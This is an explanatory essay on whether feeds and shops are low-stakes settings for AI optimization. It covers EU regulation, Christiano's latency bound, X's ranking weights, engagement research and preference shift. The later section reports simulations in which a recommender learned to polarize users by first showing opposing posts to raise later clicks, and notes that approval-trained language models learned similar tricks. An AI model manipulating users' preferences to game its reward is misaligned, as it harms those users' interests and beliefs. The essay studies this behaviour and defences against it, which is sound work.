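# Whether consumer recommendation and commerce are low-stakes settings for optimizing AI

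## What does low-stakes mean, and why are shopping and entertainment put under it?

A recommender is software that picks and orders a few items from a large stock for each user. Recommenders fill the home pages of streaming services, social network feeds and the rows of suggested products in online shops, and they choose much of the advertising around them. Many people who build or regulate AI regard this as a safe place to optimize hard, for the common-sense reason that a bad film recommendation wastes an evening but doesn't kill anyone, as a bad diagnosis can. On this view, it is better to learn what a system does with all the data and computing power a company can give it by trying it on films and shoes than on patients.

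To learn, a recommendation system needs a measure of what counts as a good pick. Nobody can supply one directly, because company logs don't record whether people are glad, on reflection, to have watched or bought something. They record engagement, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Engineers use these records to construct a quantity, such as the minutes a user will probably spend on a video, and train the system to raise it. That quantity is a proxy objective, something measurable that the system optimizes in place of what its designers or users want. The reward signal is the number the system receives after each pick, which in this example is the minutes the user actually spent. Training makes picks that earned high numbers more frequent, the new picks produce new records, and the company trains the system again on those.

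The common-sense argument is based on comparing one film recommendation with one diagnosis. But a large feed makes billions of recommendations, all with the same software. Whether the comparison holds at that scale depends on what "low-stakes" means, and people who rely on the term seldom define it.

### Who relies on the assumption

The European Union has come close to writing into law the view that shopping and entertainment are low-stakes. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalized product suggestions with spam filters and computer games among the uses that present no particular risk. But the same page also lists "recommendation algorithms" one tier higher,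 under limited risk, where transparency duties apply, so the regulator does not seem to have settled on one classification.

The European Commission, which drafted the Act, said recommenders would get a "free-pass and absence of obligations" because they present minimal or no risk to citizens' rights or safety. This comes from *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, its statement on the deal that lawmakers struck in December 2023. The Commission used much the same wording when the Act entered into force, according to SCL's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024). The European Commission (2025) still cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that 85% of AI systems would, like recommenders, be free of any requirements under the Act.

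In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted more than seven hundred changes to the draft AI Act. One of them, Amendment 740, would have put the recommenders of very large social media platforms on the high-risk list. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, log activity, arrange human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before selling them. The amendment covered only recommendations of user-generated content, so it would not have applied to recommenders for a film catalogue or a shop's stock. The final list does not include it. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, traces the idea to Green lawmakers and describes its rejection, but adds that the Act's vague provisions on access to self-employment might still bring social media recommenders into scope.

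The Act classifies AI systems by the purpose their provider intends. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a recommender built to target political advertising is high-risk, but a general content recommender that also carries political posts is not, even though it can in practice influence political opinions. A test of purpose will miss the side effects of a feed, which are almost by definition unintended. The test does have administrative appeal, since a provider knows its own purpose before launch and may not know the system's effects.

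Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, argues that this all-or-nothing sorting fits recommenders badly. He would instead consider how much a system's output influences a person's decision, whether the outcome is reversible, how transparent the system is and how much control the user keeps. The Act already considers reversibility when high-risk systems are tested on real people. Testers need those people's informed consent and must be able to reverse or disregard the outcomes, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act. The Act sets no such conditions when a feed or shop outside the high-risk list runs an A/B test, which compares two product versions on randomly assigned users.

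The same Commission is much more critical of the same software under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its endless scroll, breached the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes the company's reply that the findings were "categorically false". In July the Commission turned to Facebook and Instagram, as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports. In November it addressed the recommender itself, alleging in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the feed shows more sad or body-focused videos to users who show interest in them, harming the mental health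 of vulnerable users. None of these findings is final, and TikTok has the right to contest those against it.

The two positions are legally compatible because the AI Act classifies products by purpose, whereas the DSA's heaviest duties depend on the size of a service. The "minimal risk" label places a type of software in a tier with few duties. Regulators did not choose that tier by measuring how a feed affects hundreds of millions of users, so the label is weak evidence that such a feed is low-risk.

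Machine learning researchers draw the line in much the same place. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, list ad servers among the systems that don't need explanations, and one of their reasons for such exemptions is that a poor result has no significant consequences. Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, write that modern techniques were developed for advertising and web search, where no individual decision deeply affects a life, and that people then applied them to criminal justice and medicine. They object to that transfer but don't dispute the premise about advertising, which also concerns individual decisions.

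AI companies have extended the low-stakes argument from a type of product to a period of time. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has defended early public release this way since 2023. He argues that a company that releases its systems while they are still fairly weak makes its mistakes while the stakes are low, and can learn from them before stronger systems arrive. This is partly right, because millions of users will find faults that no test team would think to look for. But the argument also depends on the company noticing its mistakes, correcting them in time, and learning lessons that still hold for the stronger system.

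### A strict definition

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them), defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it, so retraining corrects errors before they do irreversible damage.

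He also gives a formal version. A system makes T decisions in a row, one output for each input. For decision number t, write U[t](y) for the expected value of everything that follows if the system outputs y at that point and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. From this come the two quantities that do the work:

- ρ (rho) is the most that the choice of a single output can change that value. It measures the stakes of one decision.
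- k is the latency. Developers can train on everything up to decision t in time for decision t + k, so k counts how many decisions go by before a lesson takes effect.

The low-stakes goal is a total value within

O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned system would have achieved over the same run. The O stands for "at most some fixed constant times".

The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn while they act. We can start with a run in which the system is aligned throughout and replace its decisions, one at a time, with those the real system made. Each replacement lowers U by at most ρ, and the total shortfall is the sum of these T differences. A system that never learned could therefore lose as much as ρT, while one that adjusts after each decision should lose less and less. For convex problems, roughly those where the error surface is a single bowl, mathematicians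 have proved that the usual training method, a small corrective step after every example, keeps the sum to the order of ρ√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano concedes that the proof therefore does not apply, but argues that something similar should hold if training finds the aligned system about as easily as it finds any other. For a real recommender, then, the bound is a reasonable expectation but has not been proved.

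### What the definition demands

In a low-stakes setting, decisions must be small, and ρ measures this strictly. Because U covers the whole future, an irreversible choice has a large ρ even if it looks trivial when it is made. The film-tip argument is about the typical case, which doesn't affect ρ because ρ is a maximum. If one recommendation in a billion can contribute to serious harm to a person in crisis, that recommendation sets ρ for the whole setting, however harmless the others are.

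The system must also be corrected before it does much harm. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when the product ρk, the total harm the system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with the total value at stake. The delay, k, depends on how long a decision's true effect takes to appear. A company can retrain a feed on fresh clicks within hours, but if the effect that matters is on a user's sleep, savings or opinions a year later, k is still a year. The company could try to shorten the delay by predicting late effects from early signs. Christiano leaves room for something like this, because he asks only that the system match an aligned one in expectation, given that some facts will emerge years later. But the prediction has to be right, and checking it still takes a year.

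Christiano also stipulates that AI systems must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize control from people. He has far more powerful systems in mind than a film recommender, but a feed can corrupt its feedback in a milder way, by changing the users whose clicks it learns from. A user whose tastes have drifted towards whatever the feed supplies will click on it, but those clicks will be poor evidence that the feed served that user well.

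The last requirement is a good objective. Christiano introduced the low-stakes case to isolate this problem. If there are no rare disasters and the system learns from the decisions it actually meets, most of what remains is the question of what to reward. The bound holds for a system that trains on U, the real value of its decisions. If watch time is used as a proxy for U, the same mathematics applies, but the system approaches the best achievable watch time instead. Retraining does not correct the engineers' choice of objective. In the everyday argument, the small harm from each error is a reason to worry less about the proxy, whereas in Christiano's framework it is why the proxy deserves nearly all the attention. He adds that a world of individually small decisions can still go badly wrong, by deteriorating in many small steps that people do not understand.

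### The bound in numbers

A hypothetical platform illustrates how much depends on latency. Suppose the hidden constant is 1, one time step is a week, and everything a feed does in that week counts as one decision, worth at most ρ. Over two years, or 104 weeks, the worst possible loss is 104ρ.

If the true effect of each week's picks is available for the next week's training, k is 1 and the bound is √104ρ, or about 10ρ. That is less than a tenth of 104ρ, the most that can be lost in 104 weeks. If the true effect shows only after a year, k is 52 and the bound is 52 × √104ρ, or about 530ρ, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the worst case. In general, the bound falls below the worst case only once T exceeds k², which for a latency of 52 weeks means 2,704 weeks, or 52 years.

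| Time until the true effect is usable | k | Bound over 104 weeks (worst case 104ρ) | When the bound starts to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 10ρ | after 1 week |
| Four weeks | 4 | 41ρ | after 16 weeks |
| One quarter | 13 | 133ρ | after about 3 years |
| One year | 52 | 530ρ | after 52 years |

These figures probably overstate the losses from slow feedback. A developer could rotate 52 separate learners, each responsible for one week a year, so that every learner sees the outcome of its last decision before making the next. In the convex case, each learner loses at most about ρ√(T/k), and the k learners together lose at most about ρ√(kT). With a one-year delay, this guarantee limits the loss to about 74ρ out of 104ρ, or some 70% of the worst outcome, compared with 10% with weekly feedback. It is also hard to imagine a business that ships changes every week accepting a system in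 which each learner updates only once a year.

The direction matters more than the exact formula. Two feeds with the same ρ, software and retraining schedule can sit at opposite ends of the table if one has effects that show up at once and the other has effects that take a year to appear. A music service whose main harm is playing songs people dislike belongs in the top row, because users skip those songs within seconds. A feed that slowly changes what its users believe or how they feel about themselves belongs near the bottom, though its dashboards may look just as good.

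### What counts as one decision?

The example treated a week of picks as a single decision. Dividing a setting into smaller decisions does not make it low-stakes, because k grows as ρ shrinks. Someone defending the everyday view would object that the natural unit is one item shown to one person, which makes ρ nearly zero. But if a feed shows a billion items a week, each item carries a billionth of the week's stakes, and feedback that takes a week to arrive now comes a billion decisions late. The product ρk, which is the harm possible before correction, is unchanged. Using the smaller unit also weakens Christiano's bound, because T grows too, and leaves the rotation version unchanged.

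The TikTok case illustrates another weakness of judging items one at a time. Investigators deliberately set aside videos that were illegal or broke the platform's rules. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports the officials' view that the legal material could look harmless in isolation but became damaging through repetition, in chains of hundreds or even thousands of similar videos. If they are right, the stakes of showing a clip depend on what the same person saw before it, and a moderator who judges the clip alone will approve it every time. The formal definition can account for this, since U[t] depends on everything that has already happened, but only if whoever estimates ρ considers the thousandth video in the chain as well as the first.

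At the other extreme, one decision may be a change to the ranking formula. Suppose engineers make replies count for more than likes and release the change to a billion people. Each choice of post still seems unimportant, but the choices all lean in the same direction, so their errors accumulate, whereas independent errors would largely cancel out. Counted this way, T is small, perhaps a few hundred launches a year, and ρ is whatever harm a shift in a billion people's attention can do before the company reverses the change. Few people would equate that with a wasted evening. This is also the level at which people at the company make decisions, since no person picks the individual posts.

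European data protection law has a similar ambiguity. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with credit refusals as the standard example. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, says in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that presenting specific content through a recommender may amount to a "decision" under that article, notably where it can have serious consequences for individuals. The board left open when that threshold is met, but the answer is unlikely to be the same for recommending a pair of shoes as for recommending a five-hundredth video about weight loss.

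## What do feeds and shops optimise, and how?

A film service, a social feed and an online shop build their pages in roughly the same way. Software gathers candidate items, a model predicts how the user will respond to each one, a formula turns the predictions into a score, and the items appear in order of score. The company tests changes on some of its users and keeps retraining the model on what people did. X, formerly Twitter, is the most convenient example because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

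### From a request to a ranked page

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the software first gathers a few thousand posts. One component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others search the rest of the platform for posts likely to suit that user. For each post, a model then estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026, counts about sixty such predictions per post.

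The next step multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Machine learning models estimate the probabilities, and people at the company choose the weights. A few more rules then adjust the order. For example, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it, and lowers the score of each additional post by the same author so that one account can't fill the page.

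Suppose the model estimates that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, it estimates a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. The user is more likely to enjoy A, but more likely to get into a conversation or an argument under B.

| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| Like 0.5, reply 13.5 (Twitter, 2023) | 0.185 | 0.425 | B |
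| Like 0.5, reply 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.10 | 0.17 | B |

The user and the posts are the same in every row. Post A ranks first only if a reply counts less than three times as much as a like.

The 2023 weights date from Twitter's first code release, in March of that year. Twitter published them separately because it adjusts them too often to keep them in the code, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. In the first version, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon halved the value of a reply. The revised list, which Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces, has 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for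 a reply.

X released the code for a new system in January 2026 and updated it in May. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that these versions contained mostly a demonstration model, and that X added its working weights on 13 August. A like still counts 0.5, but a reply now counts 5 and copying a post's link counts 20. Marking a post "not interested" counts −43.2, and reporting it counts −234.

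The weights multiply the predicted probabilities of actions, not counts of actions. X added a note explaining this after readers of the code calculated that one report cancels 468 likes. X also explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. A small change in the predicted probability of a rare action can still reorder a feed. Under the August weights, a 0.03% chance that the user will report B is enough to lower B's score to A's.

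In 2018, Facebook shifted weight towards comments and reshares in the name of "meaningful social interactions". Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, thought Twitter's 2023 formula closely resembled that system. In 2021, Facebook partly reversed the change by removing all the weight on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). A single weight on predicted comments treats congratulations under a wedding photo the same as a fight under a post about immigration.

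### How companies choose and test the weights

Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after a day-long workshop with 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. They distinguish four things a company might mean by its objective. The broadest are company-wide goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users. Teams have six- to twelve-month goals and measure their progress by comparison with a group of users who did not receive the new features. Each launch depends on an A/B test that usually lasts one or two weeks. The narrowest objectives are the predicted clicks and replies in the ranking formula.

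Feeds do optimize engagement, but mostly at the bottom level. Managers want something closer to retention, meaning that users keep coming back. In online shopping, the goal can be revenue or profit. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), direct optimization for money has gone furthest there.

Platforms want to know which weights on user actions produce the most retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find out. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and in past data the effect of a weight is mixed with differences between people who use a feed in different ways. Workshop participants tended to agree that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, matter more for retention than those that take little effort, which gives platforms a legitimate commercial reason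 to weight replies heavily.

Short tests can also favour the wrong feed. Facebook removed some quality measures, including its penalties for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month the group was slightly more active, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months. In both cases a two-week test would probably have favoured the feed that was worse even for the company. This is the latency problem from the strict definition of low-stakes, here with a delayed effect that the companies had a strong incentive to measure.

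### From the next click to the next visit

The ranker described so far picks the items that score best at the moment. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system to choose actions that bring the most reward over a sequence. In a feed, each action is a set of items to show on the page, chosen based on the user's recent history, and the reward can include whether the user returns the next day.

Suppose page one keeps a user for 10 minutes and gives a 60% chance that they return the next day, while page two keeps them for 8 minutes and gives a 75% chance. An ordinary ranker that maximizes minutes per visit chooses page one. If these figures hold for every visit and a user who misses a day never returns, the expected total is the minutes per visit divided by the daily chance of losing the user, or 10/0.4 = 25 minutes for page one and 8/0.25 = 32 minutes for page two. A system that learns from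 the whole sequence of visits should therefore choose page two.

Rewarding later visits instead of clicks brings the training objective closer to what managers want, but it slows feedback because the system has to wait for those visits. The usual remedy is to predict the later outcome from early signs. Some methods assume that these signs are perfect substitutes for the outcome, whereas *Impatient Bandits* (2025) treats them as imperfect indicators. Shops face the same delay, and *DCEO* (2026) tries to model the long-term value of users in shopping search. Rewarding later visits also rewards a system for changing its users so that they visit more.

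### Engagement and what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company that cared only about its users' well-being could still serve them badly if it had only their behaviour to go on. They compare it to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guests were hoping somebody would take it away.

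In their model each user has two decision-makers. System 2 is thoughtful and knows what the user really wants. System 1 is impulsive and faster. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next item without thinking about whether to stop. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
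- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1. The authors call this "moreishness".

The session has two phases. System 2 enjoys the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. It then wants to leave but can't until an item fails to hook system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gets nothing from these and loses W on each. This gives

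expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Taking v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and changing nothing but moreishness, we get:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
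| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| above 0.909 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A company tracking session length would see steady progress until its users left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit. Improving the content, by raising v and q, also lengthens sessions, so the company cannot tell from session length alone which of the two changes it has made.

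Moreish content isn't always bad in this model. If moreish items are also worth more, so that v rises from 2 towards 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the benefit climbs from 10 to nearly 15 at a moreishness of about 0.68, then falls towards zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to that point.

Retention is a better metric than session length here, because system 2 controls the decision to come back. But a user's return shows only that the visit was worth more than nothing. In the table, the user with a benefit of 1 returns as reliably as the user with a benefit of 10. The model also assumes that people accurately predict how much a visit will benefit them, which seems optimistic.

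*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real feeds have this problem, using Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalized timeline, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

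Readers preferred the algorithm's choices, but only by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a very small difference compared with the normal spread of answers. Among political tweets, they preferred those from the chronological list by 0.18 SD. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD).

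For comparison, users whom Twitter kept on a chronological timeline for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The two results are on different scales, but ranking appears to have changed how much people used Twitter far more than it improved their own opinion of what they saw.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it had fewer tweets by the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranker had already selected, so a real feed built this way might look different. The result is still a reason not to treat what people say they want as the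 correct answer. People may also ask for worthy posts that they would then ignore. If a service followed their requests and they cancelled their subscriptions, it would be hard to say which choice was sincere.

More recent work suggests where the mismatch comes from. Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared the values that 715 American X users professed in autumn 2024 with the posts in their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts in line with them. Replies made up just 6.8% of interactions, but people used them to engage with posts they disagreed with, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

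The study was observational, so it can't prove that the weight on replies was the cause. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry. Bier said that in July 2026 X gave the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. The boost in the published code is smaller. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, which quadruples the weight. That is still enough to reverse the ranking in the earlier example. If A comes from such a friend and B from a stranger, A now scores 0.25 and B about 0.13.

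An experiment described in ProMarket distinguishes attention from benefit more clearly because it measured both. The researchers showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. Yet for some toxic posts, people demanded more money for a later task that involved reading similar material.

### The case for engagement

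Engagement data still has some value. Most people would surely choose their usual film recommendations over a random draw from the catalogue, so the recommender serves them in that minimal sense. But no one would use a random draw instead, and some people switch recommendations off because they watch more than they mean to. A chronological feed is a fairer comparison, and engagement ranking narrowly beat it in the Twitter audit.

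Behaviour also agrees with satisfaction much of the time. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that asked viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers who said yes had engaged with the video more than they usually did, and those who said no had engaged less. Stray and colleagues point out that critics who want platforms to stop optimizing engagement still have to say what platforms should optimize instead.

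Companies have partial answers to that. Besides the quality measures already mentioned, five of the seven platforms at the 2023–24 workshop already surveyed users about individual items. Surveys reach few people, so platforms train a model to predict everyone else's answers and add that prediction to the score. The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so its predictions explained roughly 4% of the variation in them.

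Kuaishou attaches its survey question to about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a response, so there is at most one answer for every 10,000 views. In ordinary training, clicks and watch times would outweigh these answers. Li and colleagues therefore train a small, separate set of parameters on the answers, then nudge the main ranker towards items that those parameters score highly. They report better satisfaction in live A/B tests, and the company now uses the system.

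Kuaishou asks its question during the video, so the answer can reveal that people are watching a clip they don't like, but not how they will feel about the habit in a year. Asking people about their values may come closer to measuring that. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users choose how much weight to give different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. But such controls help only the people who use them, and Cunningham and colleagues found that usage is often low.

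### Language models as rankers

Since 2025, language-model technology has moved into this pipeline. X's ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X's engineers adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by X's sister company xAI. A chatbot's transformer predicts the next word in a sequence, while X's version uses a user's recent actions to predict what the user will do with each candidate post. It scores each post separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on the other posts in the batch.

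Older rankers relied on hundreds of clues that engineers had designed by hand. X's documentation, quoted in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, says the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its rules of thumb. But the August weights show that people still make the most important choice, which is how much each type of response counts. They made a reply worth ten likes. If that weighting is wrong, a stronger model that better predicts who will reply will make the feed follow the wrong weighting more consistently.

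Recommender systems have also adopted methods used to train chatbots. To align its ranker with the survey answers, Kuaishou adapted direct preference optimization, which developers use to make language models favour the answers people prefer. The method raises the probability of a preferred item relative to a less preferred one, while a reference model limits how far the ranker changes.

Language models could also improve the objective by judging posts. Milli and colleagues asked both GPT-4 and human readers their questions about anger, partisanship and hostility, and the two sets of labels led to broadly the same results. A platform could get such labels for every post, whereas Kuaishou gets one survey answer per 10,000 views. The platform would still have to choose how much weight to give the labels relative to a predicted reply.

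## Can a recommender change what people want?

A preference shift happens when a recommender's picks change what a user wants. The shift also changes the user's clicks, which the recommender learns from.

A recommender could change what people want in two ways. Training can give the system an incentive to change its users, because changed users lead to more reward. Tastes can also drift as a by-product of showing people more of what they clicked on before, even if training doesn't reward the drift.

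### The incentive to change users

Suppose a feed can show someone one of two kinds of content. Content A gets 0.5 clicks per visit, however often the person sees it. Content B gets 0.4 clicks on the first visit but raises the person's click rate to 0.9 on the next. A system that maximizes clicks on the current visit picks A. Over two visits, A gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks and B gets 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so a system that maximizes the total picks B.

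A system can favor B even if it gives later rewards little weight. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the reward from the next step by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. B wins if 0.4 + 0.9γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true for any γ above 0.25. The clicks also don't show why B does so well the second time. The total reward before discounting would be 1.3 whether B was a composer whose music takes two hearings to enjoy or a stream of slot-machine videos.

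Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender that changes people's opinions or tastes as a means to more engagement later. In their causal diagram, one path runs from a recommendation to a click to the reward, as the designers intended. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, which the system never observes, and from there to later clicks. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, both click on three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics, so something outside the records must affect the reward. If recommendations can change that unobserved factor, the system can increase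 its reward by changing it.

The paper distinguishes between whether a system can learn to tamper and whether it actually does. A system can learn to tamper if changing users' opinions would raise its expected reward. It actually tampers if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. The paper uses a simulation because no such world exists.

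In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on each kind. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. When users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans included this reaction because some studies of real social media users had found it. They then trained the system by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action.

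The trained system showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often than before. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The simulation didn't give centrist users this reaction to seeing the other side's posts, and the system showed them mostly centrist posts.

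Showing right-wing posts first can increase total clicks. If a user clicks on 10% of right-wing posts and 40% of left-wing posts, showing seven right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. But if those seven posts raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to the 75% ceiling, fifteen later left-wing posts get about five more clicks than they otherwise would.

A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whatever had earned the most clicks, collected a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training kept arriving at the manipulative policy anyway. The result could also be read as good news, because it suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing much reward. But the simple policy also polarizes its users a little, by accident, because its ten random posts from three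 sources include about three from the opposing side.

The simulation establishes that ordinary training can find a manipulative strategy where one exists. It can't establish that one exists on a real platform, because the authors put it there. (Language models trained on users' approval have learned comparable tricks, also with simulated users.)

Rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original tastes predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets, would remove the incentive to change those tastes. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would then keep getting a feed built for a person with no interest in it.

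### Measuring and penalizing the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before they launch it. A company uses past records of what people saw and chose to train a model of how preferences change. It then simulates its users interacting with the new recommender and tracks how their simulated preferences change.

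The company also needs some way to tell which changes in preferences to worry about. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspect, instead of trying to define bad shifts. One safe shift is no change at all, and another is the "natural" shift that people would undergo if they received random recommendations. During training, the system earns reward for items that users value now, would have valued at the start, and would have valued after a period of random recommendations.

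They tested this on simulated users who choose less randomly when they have certain tastes, so shifting users toward those tastes increases engagement. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged in three ways.

| Value judged by | One-step system | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
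| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but it did so by recommending items that the same users would at first have given a slightly negative value. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which few companies would consider a small loss. In a harder version, where the system trained only on the learned model of users, the penalty still worked and reduced engagement by about 14%.

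Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, and they had to assume a formula for how preferences turn into choices. They say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Their one-step system, which had no incentive to change users' preferences, also shifted them somewhat.

### Drift without an incentive

Suppose two equally good songs start with one play each. A service recommends one song at a time, with probability proportional to its past plays, and users play whatever the service recommends. Each song has a 1/2 chance of being recommended first. If song one is recommended first, it has two of the three plays, so its chance of being recommended next is 2/3. The probability that song one gets both recommendations is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability for song two is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 probability that each song is recommended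 once.

After n recommendations, every possible split of the n plays has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). In the long run, song one's share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, so half the time one of the songs ends up with more than 75% of plays. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In those cases, one song is more than three times as popular as the other, but it would be a mistake to infer from the play counts that it is better.

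More retraining doesn't help, because the new data come from the old recommendations. If each song begins with ten plays instead of one, however, the chance that either ends above 75% falls from 50% to just under 2%. A service can therefore avoid much of this by trying new songs on enough people before it starts recommending songs by popularity.

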